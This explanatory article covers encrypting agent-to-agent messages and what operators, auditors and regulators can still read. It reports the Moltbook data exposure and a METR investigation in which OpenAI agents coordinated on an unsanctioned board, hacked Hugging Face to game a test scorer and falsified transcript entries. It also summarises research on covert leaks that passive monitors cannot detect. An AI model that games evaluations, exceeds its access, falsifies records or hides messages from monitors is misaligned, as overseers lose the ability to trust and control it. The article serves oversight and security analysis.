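# Encryption of messages between AI agents and access for oversight

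## Who can read a message between two agents

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that sends messages and takes actions for a person or an organisation. Agents that work for different companies ask each other for prices, place orders, share passwords and customer details, and give each other instructions. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading these messages, but it can also block those with a reason to read them, such as the company that runs an agent and must answer for what it did, an auditor, a court or a regulator. Oversight access is their ability to learn what agents said to each other. How much encryption reduces that access depends on where a message is decrypted and on whose machine.

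### A purchase through a broker

A bicycle maker needs 20,000 brake cables by March. It rents a purchasing agent from a procurement-software company, which runs the agent in its own account with one cloud provider. The cable supplier has built a sales agent and runs it in a different cloud. Both sides have accounts with a broker, a trading platform that passes messages between agents and stores them until the receiving agent is ready. The purchasing agent offers €1.62 a cable. The sales agent asks for €1.80, or €1.70 if the bicycle maker buys 30,000. The purchasing agent is authorized to pay up to €1.85 and should not disclose that limit.

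The bicycle maker and the supplier are the principals, the organisations on whose behalf the agents act. An agent's operator runs it and controls the machine or account it runs on. The supplier operates its own agent, but the procurement company operates the bicycle maker's, so the bicycle maker sees only as much of the negotiation as that company chooses to show it. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), a draft that lapsed in September, requires an agent's credentials to keep its identity separate from its principal's, so that others can tell who acted and for whom. It also places a gateway, a checkpoint that enforces policy on passing messages, at the edge of each organisation. Gateways and brokers are both intermediaries, systems that carry messages between agents.

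Each agent also depends on two other companies. A cloud host owns the machine it runs on, and a model provider runs the language model that reads the incoming offer and writes the reply, often on the provider's own servers. Outsiders may also want access, including the bicycle maker's auditor, a competition authority, and an attacker who wants the prices or, preferably, a working login.

The offer travels by Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). An A2A agent publishes a "card" stating what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Other agents then send it messages, which it groups into tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic's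 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its software kits at over 400 million a month. In MCP, a host application runs one or more clients, which exchange requests with servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop whose inventory agent uses MCP to retrieve data. The purchasing agent would do the same to look up how many cables the factory has left.

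Information passes from one protocol to the other. When the offer arrives, the sales agent may copy the quantity and delivery date into an MCP request to a third company's warehouse system. The bicycle maker's plans then travel over a connection that the operator of the bicycle maker's agent does not see or encrypt. No single log records the whole path because, as Ghumare points out, each layer of such a request has its own monitoring.

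### Keys, signatures and TLS

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the right key. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the message. The usual method, AES, is fast and works for messages of any length. Even its shortest key, at 128 bits, has 2¹²⁸ possible values for an attacker to try. But two agents that have never met need to share a key first, and they cannot safely send it over a line that someone may be tapping.

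Public-key cryptography lets two agents agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read. Each agent holds a pair of linked values, a private one that it never sends and a public one that anybody may see. In Diffie–Hellman key agreement, both agents start from two public numbers, such as 23 and 5. The purchasing agent picks a secret exponent, 8, and divides 5⁸ by 23 to get the remainder 16. The sales agent picks 13 and gets 21. They exchange 16 and 21 in the open. The purchasing agent then raises 21 to the power 8, the sales agent raises 16 to the power 13, and both divide by 23 to get the remainder 3, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 16 and 21 but neither exponent. Trial and error would find an exponent within seconds for numbers this small, but no published method can do so in a feasible time on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits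 long.

An attacker who can alter traffic can also agree on a separate key with each side, then read the messages and pass them along. Digital signatures prevent this. The sender uses a private key to compute a short value from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes €1.62 to €1.92, the check fails. A signature doesn't hide the text, but it shows which key signed it and that it hasn't changed since. Someone still has to vouch for whose key it is.

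Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, combines these methods. The purchasing agent's machine connects to the broker and sends a public value for key agreement. The broker sends back its own public value, a certificate and a signature. The certificate, issued by a recognised authority, ties the broker's web address to a public key, and the signature is made with the matching private key. The purchasing agent's machine checks both, then the two ends compute the same symmetric keys and use them to encrypt everything they send afterwards. The A2A specification requires encrypted connections for agents in real use and recommends TLS 1.3, the current version, or later.

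### One hop at a time, or all the way

TLS is a form of transport encryption, designed to protect a message while it travels from one machine to the next. In the example, one TLS connection runs from the purchasing agent to the broker and another from the broker to the sales agent. The broker decrypts the €1.62 offer when it arrives and encrypts it again to send it on, so it holds the plaintext in between.

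*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), an individual draft that proposes an encryption layer for A2A, lists who can read everything under this arrangement: a gateway, a broker, a hosting provider, or the platform that operates either agent. Storing messages prolongs the exposure. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* warns that transport encryption stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue, and that the receiving agent cannot tell if someone alters it there. AWS advises agents to sign their messages, and operators to encrypt stored ones with separate keys for separate zones of trust, so that one stolen key does not open everything. It also considers TLS with a login check typically sufficient for agents that talk directly within one such zone. That seems right for a company whose agents talk only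 to each other on its own machines, since it has little to hide from its own relay. The brake-cable deal is different because the broker works for neither principal alone and may also serve the supplier's competitors.

End-to-end encryption prevents the broker from reading the messages. The two agents agree on a key, the purchasing agent encrypts the offer before it leaves the machine, and the broker forwards ciphertext that it has no key to decrypt. Messaging apps such as Signal use this method, and Chapman's draft adapts Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted groups, for agents. The encrypted messages usually still travel over TLS.

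The A2A specification recommends protecting credentials from intermediate agents, but it gives no such advice for other content, such as prices and delivery dates. If an agent asks for a password or access token partway through a task and the reply passes through a chain of other agents, every agent in the chain can read it. The specification therefore says credentials should preferably be sent through a separate secure channel. When they are sent in messages, it recommends making sensitive ones readable only to the agent that asked, for example by encrypting them.

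End-to-end encryption hides a message's content from the broker but not its metadata, which includes the sender, recipient, time and size. A broker that sees the purchasing agent exchange messages with three suppliers on Monday and only one on Tuesday can guess which supplier is winning. Chapman states that neither MLS nor the draft protects against this kind of analysis. Protocol design also affects what counts as metadata. In a sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July release, the tool's name appears in both the web headers and the body, while the search term appears only in the body. If only the body of such a request were encrypted, every gateway along the way could still see which tool the agent was using.

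The table shows what each party can access in the example, assuming ordinary cloud machines and models that the operators rent from an outside provider. Any party that can read the plaintext can also read the metadata.

| Party | No encryption | TLS on each hop | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents and their operators | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Model provider of either agent | Plaintext of whatever the agent passes to the model | The same | The same |
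| Cloud host of either agent | Plaintext, if it inspects the machine | The same | The same |
| Broker | Plaintext | Plaintext | Metadata |
| Attacker tapping a network line | Plaintext | Metadata | Metadata |
| Auditor or regulator | Nothing, unless someone hands it over | The same | The same |

The top three rows are the same in every column. In an end-to-end encrypted chat between two people, the "ends" are their phones, while an agent's end is a process on a rented machine. To do its work, the agent has to decrypt the offer and usually has to send the text to a language model running elsewhere. End-to-end encryption therefore stops the broker from reading agents' messages but doesn't change what the operators, hosts and model providers can read.

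### Four demands for access

The bicycle maker wants to conceal its €1.85 limit and how badly it needs the cables by March. The supplier wants to conceal its costs and the discounts it gives other customers, information that trade-secret law may protect. Employees on both sides have a privacy interest in their names and contact details, which appear in the messages. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of private data and agents that impersonate other agents among the risks when agents of different organisations work together. Auditors and authorities want to be able to find out about fraud, price-fixing or an agent that has gone wrong. People who argue about "access" to agent messages often want different things, and encryption affects each of these demands differently.

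If the procurement company wants to know why its agent accepted €1.80, it can read the messages even if they were encrypted between the agents, because they appear in plaintext on the machine it runs. It only needs to have kept a record. A2A's guidance for businesses recommends detailed logs on both the sending and receiving sides, with task numbers for matching the two. Under the specification, logs must leave out credentials and personal data unless they are needed and properly protected, so even a careful log can be incomplete.

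The procurement company may also suspect that the sales agent is quoting a rival €1.55, or telling that rival how many cables the bicycle maker needs. It already has every message the sales agent sent to its own agent, but not the sales agent's instructions, tool requests or conversations with other customers. The main obstacle is that A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without opening their memory or tools to each other. Turning off encryption would therefore show the procurement company nothing more, though it would expose more to the broker and anyone on the network. To see the missing records, the company would need the supplier's agreement or a court order.

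An auditor who arrives a year later, with both sides' knowledge, may find that the keys are gone. Many end-to-end systems delete keys as they go to achieve forward secrecy, which means that keys stolen today do not decrypt messages sent earlier. The same deletion prevents anyone from opening the ciphertext left on the broker's disks. The auditor has to work from the copies the operators kept, and an operator could have edited its copy. TLS does not help detect such edits, because it authenticates a connection and leaves no proof of what anyone said over it. If the sales agent signed its €1.70 offer, the auditor can check that signature long after the session ended. A missing message is harder to detect, because a signature proves that a document is genuine but not that the file is complete. King and colleagues allow for an optional evidence service with tamper-evident logs, which could narrow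 that gap if both sides report to it.

The police or an intelligence service may want to read the negotiation without the parties finding out. Asking either operator would give the investigation away. With TLS on each hop, they can go to the broker, which can copy the plaintext without the agents noticing. With end-to-end encryption, the broker can hand over only metadata and ciphertext. The state must then turn to a cloud host or a model provider, break into one of the machines, or rely on exceptional access, a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages that is built into the system in advance. End-to-end encryption obstructs this demand for covert access more directly than the other three demands.

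### Decrypted and still unclear

An auditor who can decrypt a message may still not understand it. An A2A message can contain text, raw bytes, structured data or a link to a file. The message that closed the deal may contain only an acceptance of option 3 in quote 8841 and a link that stopped working months ago. To understand it, the auditor needs the quote, the file and the stock figures that the purchasing agent looked up over MCP just before it agreed. Chapman's draft would help somewhat because it requires each message to name its data format and the purpose of the disclosure, but neither field would record why the agent accepted. The operators would have to store the quote, the file and the tool results along with the messages.

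## What readable agent messages have revealed and exposed

In two incidents in 2026, large numbers of agents exchanged messages without end-to-end encryption, and outsiders later read them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, anyone on the internet could open private conversations, some of which contained credentials for other services. At OpenAI, readable messages helped investigators work out how hundreds of agents came to attack another company, but only weeks afterwards and at great expense.

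### Private messages on Moltbook

Moltbook opened to the public on 28 January 2026, according to AI CERTS's *Wiz Reveals Moltbook Database Security Breach, 1.5M Keys Exposed*. Agents use it to post, comment, vote and send each other private messages. Within days, posts appeared with requests for encrypted channels that neither the server nor humans could read. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelling that agents were discussing "even how to speak privately".

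Anyone could read the private messages between agents on Moltbook. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Many websites publish such a key, which is harmless if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook's database had none. Wiz could read 4,060 private conversations between agents, 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, and about 35,000 email addresses. In some of the conversations, agents had passed each other OpenAI API keys, which let software use OpenAI's models at the key owner's expense. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed off the private messages about two hours later and the last exposed tables by 01:00.

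End-to-end encryption would have kept the OpenAI keys out of this leak, because the database would have held the messages only as ciphertext. Encrypting the server's disks would not have helped, since a database decrypts its records for any request it accepts, and this one accepted requests from strangers. Encrypting messages would also not have protected the login tokens, which an attacker could use to post and send messages as any agent on the site. Moltbook stopped the leak by restricting access, without encrypting anything, but with end-to-end encryption the one missing setting would have exposed much less.

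The key also allowed edits to posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing a live post after Moltbook had secured the private messages. An attacker could have done the same to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents read. Anybody could have rewritten any post until Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, so a copy of the site from before then is poor evidence of what the agents originally wrote.

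Moltbook is also poor evidence because its "agents" may not have been independent of one another, or even AIs. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per person. One person could register any number of accounts with a short program, or post as an agent by sending a simple web request, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Fortune (2026) thought this finding could discredit the myth that Moltbook's admirers had built.

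These figures show that a few people ran many accounts and that humans could easily have written posts themselves, but not who wrote the appeals for encrypted channels. An owner may have typed them or told an agent to write something similar, or an agent may have written them unprompted. The appeals are therefore weak evidence that AI agents want to hide from people. Even full access to the database could not settle this, because it linked each post to an account, and the account could belong to anyone.

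### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

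OpenAI ran the system that hosted the board, and its staff could have read the board. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using another such board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the affected system offline after an outage in early July, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Nobody had raised the alarm from reading the board when, on 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by internal accounts finally prompted OpenAI to respond.

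OpenAI had the messages in plaintext and had received some warnings, but it had no one whose job was to read the messages and decide what they meant. Encryption therefore did not keep OpenAI from finding out in time.

### Making sense of 1.2 million entries

METR's investigators worked from a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of a single agent's actions and reasoning.

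About 87% of the board's entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to post. METR identified 5,855 files among them and reassembled 4,489, but its investigators ran or inspected far fewer. The remaining entries, roughly 63,000, were ordinary messages, many of them strings of abbreviations and task numbers. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for help, named its task, and added only "no consumer" and "seek idea". The agent's transcript showed what it meant. Nothing in the target program used the output of the flaw that the agent had to exploit, so the agent had concluded that its task was impossible. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. METR suggests that they shared the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Human readers lacked that context, and METR says it never worked out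 what two phrases in one message meant.

The messages recorded who asked whom for what, but the investigators mostly had to turn to the agents' transcripts to learn why. An AI model reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting access to, or information about, the program that scored the test. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they hoped to find a way to trick the scorer. An auditor who could read only the board would have seen the requests, but might easily have mistaken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers.

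Comparing the two collections also exposed a gap in the transcripts. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out 15 that concerned the attack, and found only three of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much wider set, and in a new sample METR could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent. Without the board, METR could hardly have told how much was missing from the first transcripts. Companies whose agents trade with each other could run the same check if each kept its own log, as A2A's guidance recommends.

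Even the fuller set included at least 96 transcripts with entries that agents had falsified. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

### The price of reading

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free API credits, which they used at a rate of about $300 per transcript, although that figure includes some spending on analysing the board. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per minute. It had to switch off safety filters on the model they used for the analysis because the filters interfered with work on hacking material.

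Nearly all of this money paid for AI analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed hierarchies of other agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but they did not have time to read the results of some searches properly.

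The analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One overlooked a large part of the data when it drew a chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent passed off a malicious act as routine work, the first analyst did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. A second analyst, who was asked to review the case, thought the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the act.

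GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, no human team could have finished analyzing this much material in six days.

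This case was unusually hard because the agents had invented their own shorthand for a highly technical subject. Offers for brake cables should be much easier to follow. But a busy trading platform could carry as many messages in an ordinary week, and its auditor would also have to choose between reading a sample and trusting an AI to read the rest. METR's investigators also had OpenAI's cooperation, including conversations with nine of its researchers, and could publish most of what they found, though OpenAI removed some details to protect its intellectual property.

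### Signed, but still readable

On the morning of 13 July, one agent posted that it had accidentally written in another's name and set off an unwanted response. A different agent had noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted public keys and together had sent 429 signed messages. Several signed orders to go ahead, wait or stop, where a forgery could do the most damage.

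Each signature followed the readable text of its message and hid nothing. The signatures helped the investigation because METR could test them against the 19 keys. But no outside authority had vouched for the keys. Agents announced their own, so later signatures showed only that the same key holder was still writing. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

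METR describes no encrypted messages on the board, but its inventory lists 28 files in the format that OpenSSL, a common encryption tool, produces when it encrypts a file with a password. METR does not comment on these files. The agents knew how to encrypt data, and OpenAI mentions one that encrypted a data archive before uploading it. If the agents had also encrypted their messages, someone with only a copy of the board would have seen only ciphertext. OpenAI would still have had the transcripts, because it ran the agents and recorded what they wrote and thought.

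### What a reader cannot certify

The messages discussed so far were hard to understand, but they meant what they appeared to mean. Ordinary-looking text can also leak information through a hidden meaning that only the intended receiver picks up. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what an auditor can establish about such leaks from reading the messages alone.

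Their passive auditor reads every message but changes none. They make its job easier than it would be in practice by letting it know how an honest agent would write and exactly how often each possible message occurs. However, it has no trusted record of the private data the agent could see when it wrote each message.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads incident reports and forwards each to one of 16 destinations. The reports also contain private details that the receiver does not need. Identifying one of 16 equally likely destinations takes four bits of information, equivalent to the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The researchers construct two agents that send every report to the right place and whose messages have identical statistics. One agent reveals only the four bits that identify the destination, while the other also reveals a fifth bit, which is a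 private fact. No test on the messages can distinguish the two agents, even if the auditor also learns the correct destination of every report.

In general, they prove that the total amount an agent reveals can lie anywhere in the range

I_R ≤ total information revealed ≤ I_R + C_R

where I_R is what the messages convey about the task, and C_R is the most private information that could be added without changing anything the auditor sees. In the example I_R is four bits and C_R is one. Reading more messages does not narrow the range if the agent keeps the statistics of the whole exchange unchanged.

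A passive audit can certify how much an agent reveals only when C_R is zero. For this to hold, in every possible state, the task must either already determine the rest of the private data or allow only one correct message. A delivery confirmation that must contain only the order number and date would qualify, but a free-text negotiation would not, because the purchasing agent could word the same €1.62 offer in hundreds of ways.

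Pandey and colleagues also tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. In 8,192 test rounds, a receiver recovered a private yes-or-no fact every time, while the leaking agent forwarded 98.6% of reports correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest agent. Each monitor's score was how often it rated a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. General-purpose monitors scored between 0.49 and 0.50. A monitor that knew exactly how the agent leaked scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. Against a second agent, designed to keep the statistics unchanged, that monitor scored only 0.54 on batches of 16, and the receiver still recovered the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

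The experiment used one small model and 64 made-up records, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents leak in this way. The proofs do not depend on the model, but they cover only whether an auditor can rule out a leak. Reading messages still catches whatever agents write openly, and they wrote a great deal openly in both of the year's incidents. If a regulator obtains decrypted messages and finds nothing wrong in them, that is weaker evidence than it may seem that nothing leaked.

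An auditor who also has a trusted record of the private data behind each message can measure the leak directly. METR came closer to having such a record than most auditors will, because its transcripts contained what the agents had seen as well as what they sent. But the record exposes all the private data to the auditor. Even with the record, the auditor can't measure the leak if the two agents share a secret key that the auditor doesn't have.

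The alternative is to limit what agents can send. In the experiment, Pandey and colleagues had a program replace each message with one of 17 fixed messages, one for each of the 16 destinations and one for a rejection. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but recovery of the private fact fell to 49.95%, no better than chance. This protection also works against agents that share a key, but not for receivers that need free text, such as a sales agent that negotiates in prose.

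## End-to-end encryption in current agent protocols

Neither A2A nor MCP encrypts messages end to end. Both protect the connection and can check who is calling, but they leave end-to-end encryption to extensions or to a separate layer that carries their messages. Developers have published several designs for adding it. AgentMesh, SLIM and Chapman's draft can all hide message content from the carrier, but they expose different metadata and suit different kinds of conversation.

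### Connections and logins

An A2A agent's card lists the login methods the agent accepts. A calling agent gets its credentials outside the protocol and sends them in the headers of every request, and the receiving agent must check them each time. The A2A specification keeps identity out of the messages, so a stored message doesn't prove who sent it unless somebody signed it.

Login is optional in MCP. A server that requires it should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard in which an authorization server issues the client an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) ties each token to one server. The client names the server when it requests the token, and every server must reject tokens meant for another. A malicious warehouse system therefore can't use the token it received from the sales agent at the supplier's bank. But these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them,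 and the client sends one with every request. A gateway that decrypts TLS between the client and server sees the tokens as well as the content.

Request headers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) now name the method and tool, so gateways can route and authorize requests without opening the body. Developers could therefore encrypt the body more easily without breaking the gateways. The extensions named in MCP's July release cover long-running tasks, embedded apps and company-managed logins, and none encrypts content.

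Developers can add encryption to A2A either by writing a custom binding, which carries A2A messages over something other than ordinary web requests, or by defining an extension that agents list in their cards. If a calling agent asks for an extension that the other agent doesn't support, the other agent should normally ignore the extension and carry on. This is harmless for an extension that formats citations, one of the specification's examples, but if an encryption extension is ignored, the caller has to notice and stop, or its messages will go out in plaintext. An agent can prevent this for incoming calls by marking the extension as required in its card.

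### Starting a session with an agent that is offline

Ordinary Diffie–Hellman needs a public value from each side, so the purchasing agent would have to wait if the sales agent were offline. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (2026), a draft specification in the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, uses Signal's solution. Each agent leaves a bundle of public keys with a registry in advance, and other agents use the bundle to start an encrypted session without waiting for a reply.

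The sales agent's bundle contains a long-term identity key, a pre-key signed with that key, and a supply of one-time pre-keys. The agent should replace the signed pre-key every seven days. The registry hands out each one-time pre-key only once, and the agent should keep at least ten in stock.

The purchasing agent fetches the bundle, checks the signature and generates a one-off key for this session. It then runs Diffie–Hellman up to four times, each time with a different pair of keys, a method called X3DH (Extended Triple Diffie–Hellman). The table shows the steps with 5 and 23, the public numbers used earlier. AgentMesh does the equivalent on an elliptic curve, with 32-byte keys.

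| Value | Purchasing agent's key | Sales agent's key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH1 | Identity key (secret 8, public 16) | Signed pre-key (secret 6, public 8) | 4 |
| DH2 | One-off key (secret 3, public 10) | Identity key (secret 13, public 21) | 15 |
| DH3 | One-off key (secret 3, public 10) | Signed pre-key (secret 6, public 8) | 6 |
| DH4 | One-off key (secret 3, public 10) | One-time pre-key (secret 9, public 11) | 20 |

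For DH1, the purchasing agent raises 8 to the power 8, while the sales agent raises 16 to the power 6. Both get the remainder 4. The purchasing agent sends its two public values along with its first encrypted message, so the sales agent can work out all four results when it comes back online. Each agent then joins the results end to end and feeds them into HKDF, a function that turns such material into a fixed-length key:

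SK = HKDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4)

SK is the shared secret. Someone posing as the purchasing agent could not compute DH1 without that agent's identity secret, and someone posing as the sales agent could not compute DH2 without the sales agent's identity secret. DH3 and DH4 make SK also depend on keys that the agents later delete.

DH4 is the biggest obstacle to reading the messages later, because it depends on a one-time key that the sales agent deletes immediately after use. If the registry has run out of one-time keys, the agents use only the first three values. Somebody who recorded the traffic and later obtained the sales agent's identity and pre-key secrets could then recompute SK and read whatever the purchasing agent sent before the first reply. The registry keeps a replaced pre-key for another 14 days so that sessions in progress can finish, so the sales agent may hold the matching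 secret for about three weeks.

### A new key for every message

From SK onwards, AgentMesh uses Signal's Double Ratchet, which gives every message its own key. Each agent keeps a chain key for sending and another for receiving. HMAC-SHA256 is a function that mixes a key with an input to produce 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. If CK stands for a chain key and MK for a message key, then for message number n, counting from 0, the agent computes

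MKₙ = HMAC(CKₙ, 1)

CKₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CKₙ, 2)

and then deletes the old chain key. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its €1.62 offer, then a delivery date, then a reminder. The steps are:

| Message | Starts from | Encrypted with | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | CK₀ | MK₀ | CK₁ |
| Delivery date | CK₁ | MK₁ | CK₂ |
| Reminder | CK₂ | MK₂ | CK₃ |

After the reminder, only CK₃ remains. A thief who copies it can compute the keys for the fourth and fifth messages, but decrypting the offer requires MK₀, which comes from CK₀. Even with a recording of all three ciphertexts, the thief would have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ possible 32-byte values to get from CK₃ back to CK₂.

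A second ratchet limits how long the thief can keep reading new messages. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the replying agent includes a new Diffie–Hellman public value, which both agents use to start new chains. If the thief has copied everything the purchasing agent held after the reminder, the thief can still read the sales agent's next reply. When the purchasing agent receives that reply, it generates a fresh secret, and the thief can't read messages protected by it unless the break-in is still going on. This works well for haggling, where both agents reply often. But an agent that sends status reports all day without getting an encrypted reply stays on one chain, so a thief could keep reading its reports indefinitely.

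Late messages weaken the protection for past messages. If the reminder arrives first, the sales agent computes MK₀ and MK₁ before MK₂ and stores them until the other two messages arrive. By default, it may store up to 100 such keys per session. A relay that deliberately held back the offer would cause the offer's key to remain on the sales agent's machine, where an investigator or thief could find it.

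Backups are probably the bigger problem. AgentMesh saves the state of both ratchets so that a session can survive a restart, and Microsoft's *E2E Encrypted Agent Messaging*, a tutorial, does this with a single line of code. Anyone who finds an old copy of that state containing CK₀ can run the two formulas forwards to get MK₀, MK₁ and MK₂. Operators often back up cloud machines by copying whole disks, and such a copy could preserve keys that the agent has since deleted.

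### What AgentMesh's relay and registry learn

AgentMesh's relay stores messages for offline agents for up to 72 hours by default and deletes each one when the recipient confirms receipt. According to Microsoft, the relay can access both agents' identifiers, a message number, the time, the size and the ciphertext. Each message's unencrypted header also contains the sender's current public value and the message's position in the chain, which reveal to the relay when the conversation changes direction.

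The subject of the conversation may also be visible to the relay. Before the agents exchange keys, the one starting the session sends a signed but unencrypted "knock" through the relay so that the other can decide whether to talk. In Microsoft's example, the knock includes the task, "Process customer refund #12345", and a request for permission to write payments. In the brake-cable deal, an equally detailed knock would show the broker what the bicycle maker wants to buy.

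The registry holds each agent's declared abilities and can track which agents request whose keys. Microsoft warns that a compromised registry could also hand out substitute keys, place itself between two agents and read all their messages. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public signing key, so a sender that got the identifier from a reliable source could detect a false key by recomputing the hash. But the specification's steps for starting a session include only a check of the pre-key's signature, which a registry could pass by replacing the signing key as well. The attack exposes only sessions that begin after the substitution.

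### One key tree for a whole group

AgentMesh connects agents only in pairs. If 100 agents all need to talk to one another, they need 4,950 sessions (100 × 99 / 2), and an agent has to encrypt a message 99 times to send it to all the others. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of routing nodes that carries A2A, MCP and other messages between agents and supports groups directly. With MLS switched on, a sender encrypts each message once for the whole group.

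MLS, which Barnes (2023) sets out in *RFC 9420 MLS*, arranges a group's keys in a binary tree. With eight agents, A to H, it looks like this:

```
                root
            /          \
        ABCD            EFGH
       /    \          /    \
     AB      CD      EF      GH
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

Each node in the tree has a key pair. An agent holds only the secret keys on the path from its own leaf to the root, so A holds those for A, AB, ABCD and the root. All eight agents share the root's secret and combine it with a secret carried over from earlier to compute their message keys.

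Suppose A needs to replace its keys because someone may have stolen them. It picks a new secret and uses it to compute new secrets for AB, ABCD and the root in turn, each from the one below. It encrypts the AB secret for B, which can compute the other two from it. It encrypts the ABCD secret with CD's public key, so that both C and D can read it, and the root secret with EFGH's public key. Three encryptions therefore reach all seven other agents. Doubling the group adds one level to the tree and one encryption to the update, so the number of encryptions grows with log₂ n for a group of n agents. A group of 100 needs at most seven, compared with 99 if A encrypted a new secret separately for each of the others.

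That holds when the tree is full, but *MLS meets Matrix* notes that points in the tree can also be "blank", meaning that they have no key. When a member leaves, MLS blanks the points above it, because that member knew their secrets. A then has to encrypt separately for the branches below each blank point. In a group whose members constantly come and go, an update could take nearly as much work as writing to everyone individually, until later updates fill the blank points.

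A newcomer first publishes a key package, which serves the same purpose as AgentMesh's key bundle. In SLIM, one agent in the group acts as moderator and decides who joins and leaves. The moderator proposes to add the newcomer and issues a Commit, the message that puts the change into effect and replaces the keys on the moderator's own path. According to the documentation from AGNTCY, the open-source project behind SLIM, each existing member receives the Commit, updates its copy of the tree and confirms. The moderator then sends the newcomer a Welcome, which contains the secrets it needs to take part.

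The group has now entered a new epoch, a period with its own keys. The newcomer gets no secrets from earlier epochs, so it can't read what the others wrote before it arrived. The same would apply to an auditor that joined as a member. When the moderator removes an agent, the Commit encrypts the new secrets only for the remaining members. Within an epoch, each sender uses its own chain of single-use keys, much like the first ratchet in AgentMesh. MLS requires members to delete each key after using it.

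An existing member that misses a Commit stays in the old epoch and can't decrypt anything the others send afterwards. Chapman's draft had this kind of fault until its latest version, which requires whoever issues a Commit to deliver it to every current member. If delivery fails for some of them, the agents have to drop the session and start again. Any messages a member failed to decrypt in the meantime will also be missing from its operator's records.

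The tree is of little use in the brake-cable deal, which involves only two agents. A buyer that negotiates with 99 suppliers needs 99 separate sessions, far fewer than the 4,950 needed to connect every pair of the 100 agents. It wouldn't want one big group because every supplier could then read the others' bids. The latest SLIM draft lets an agent send one request to many others through a group, but collecting quotes this way could show each supplier its rivals' prices. AGNTCY describes group sessions as delivering every message to every participant, which may include the replies. A group makes more sense for agents that work on a shared problem, such as several carriers rerouting a late shipment.

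### What SLIM's routing nodes see

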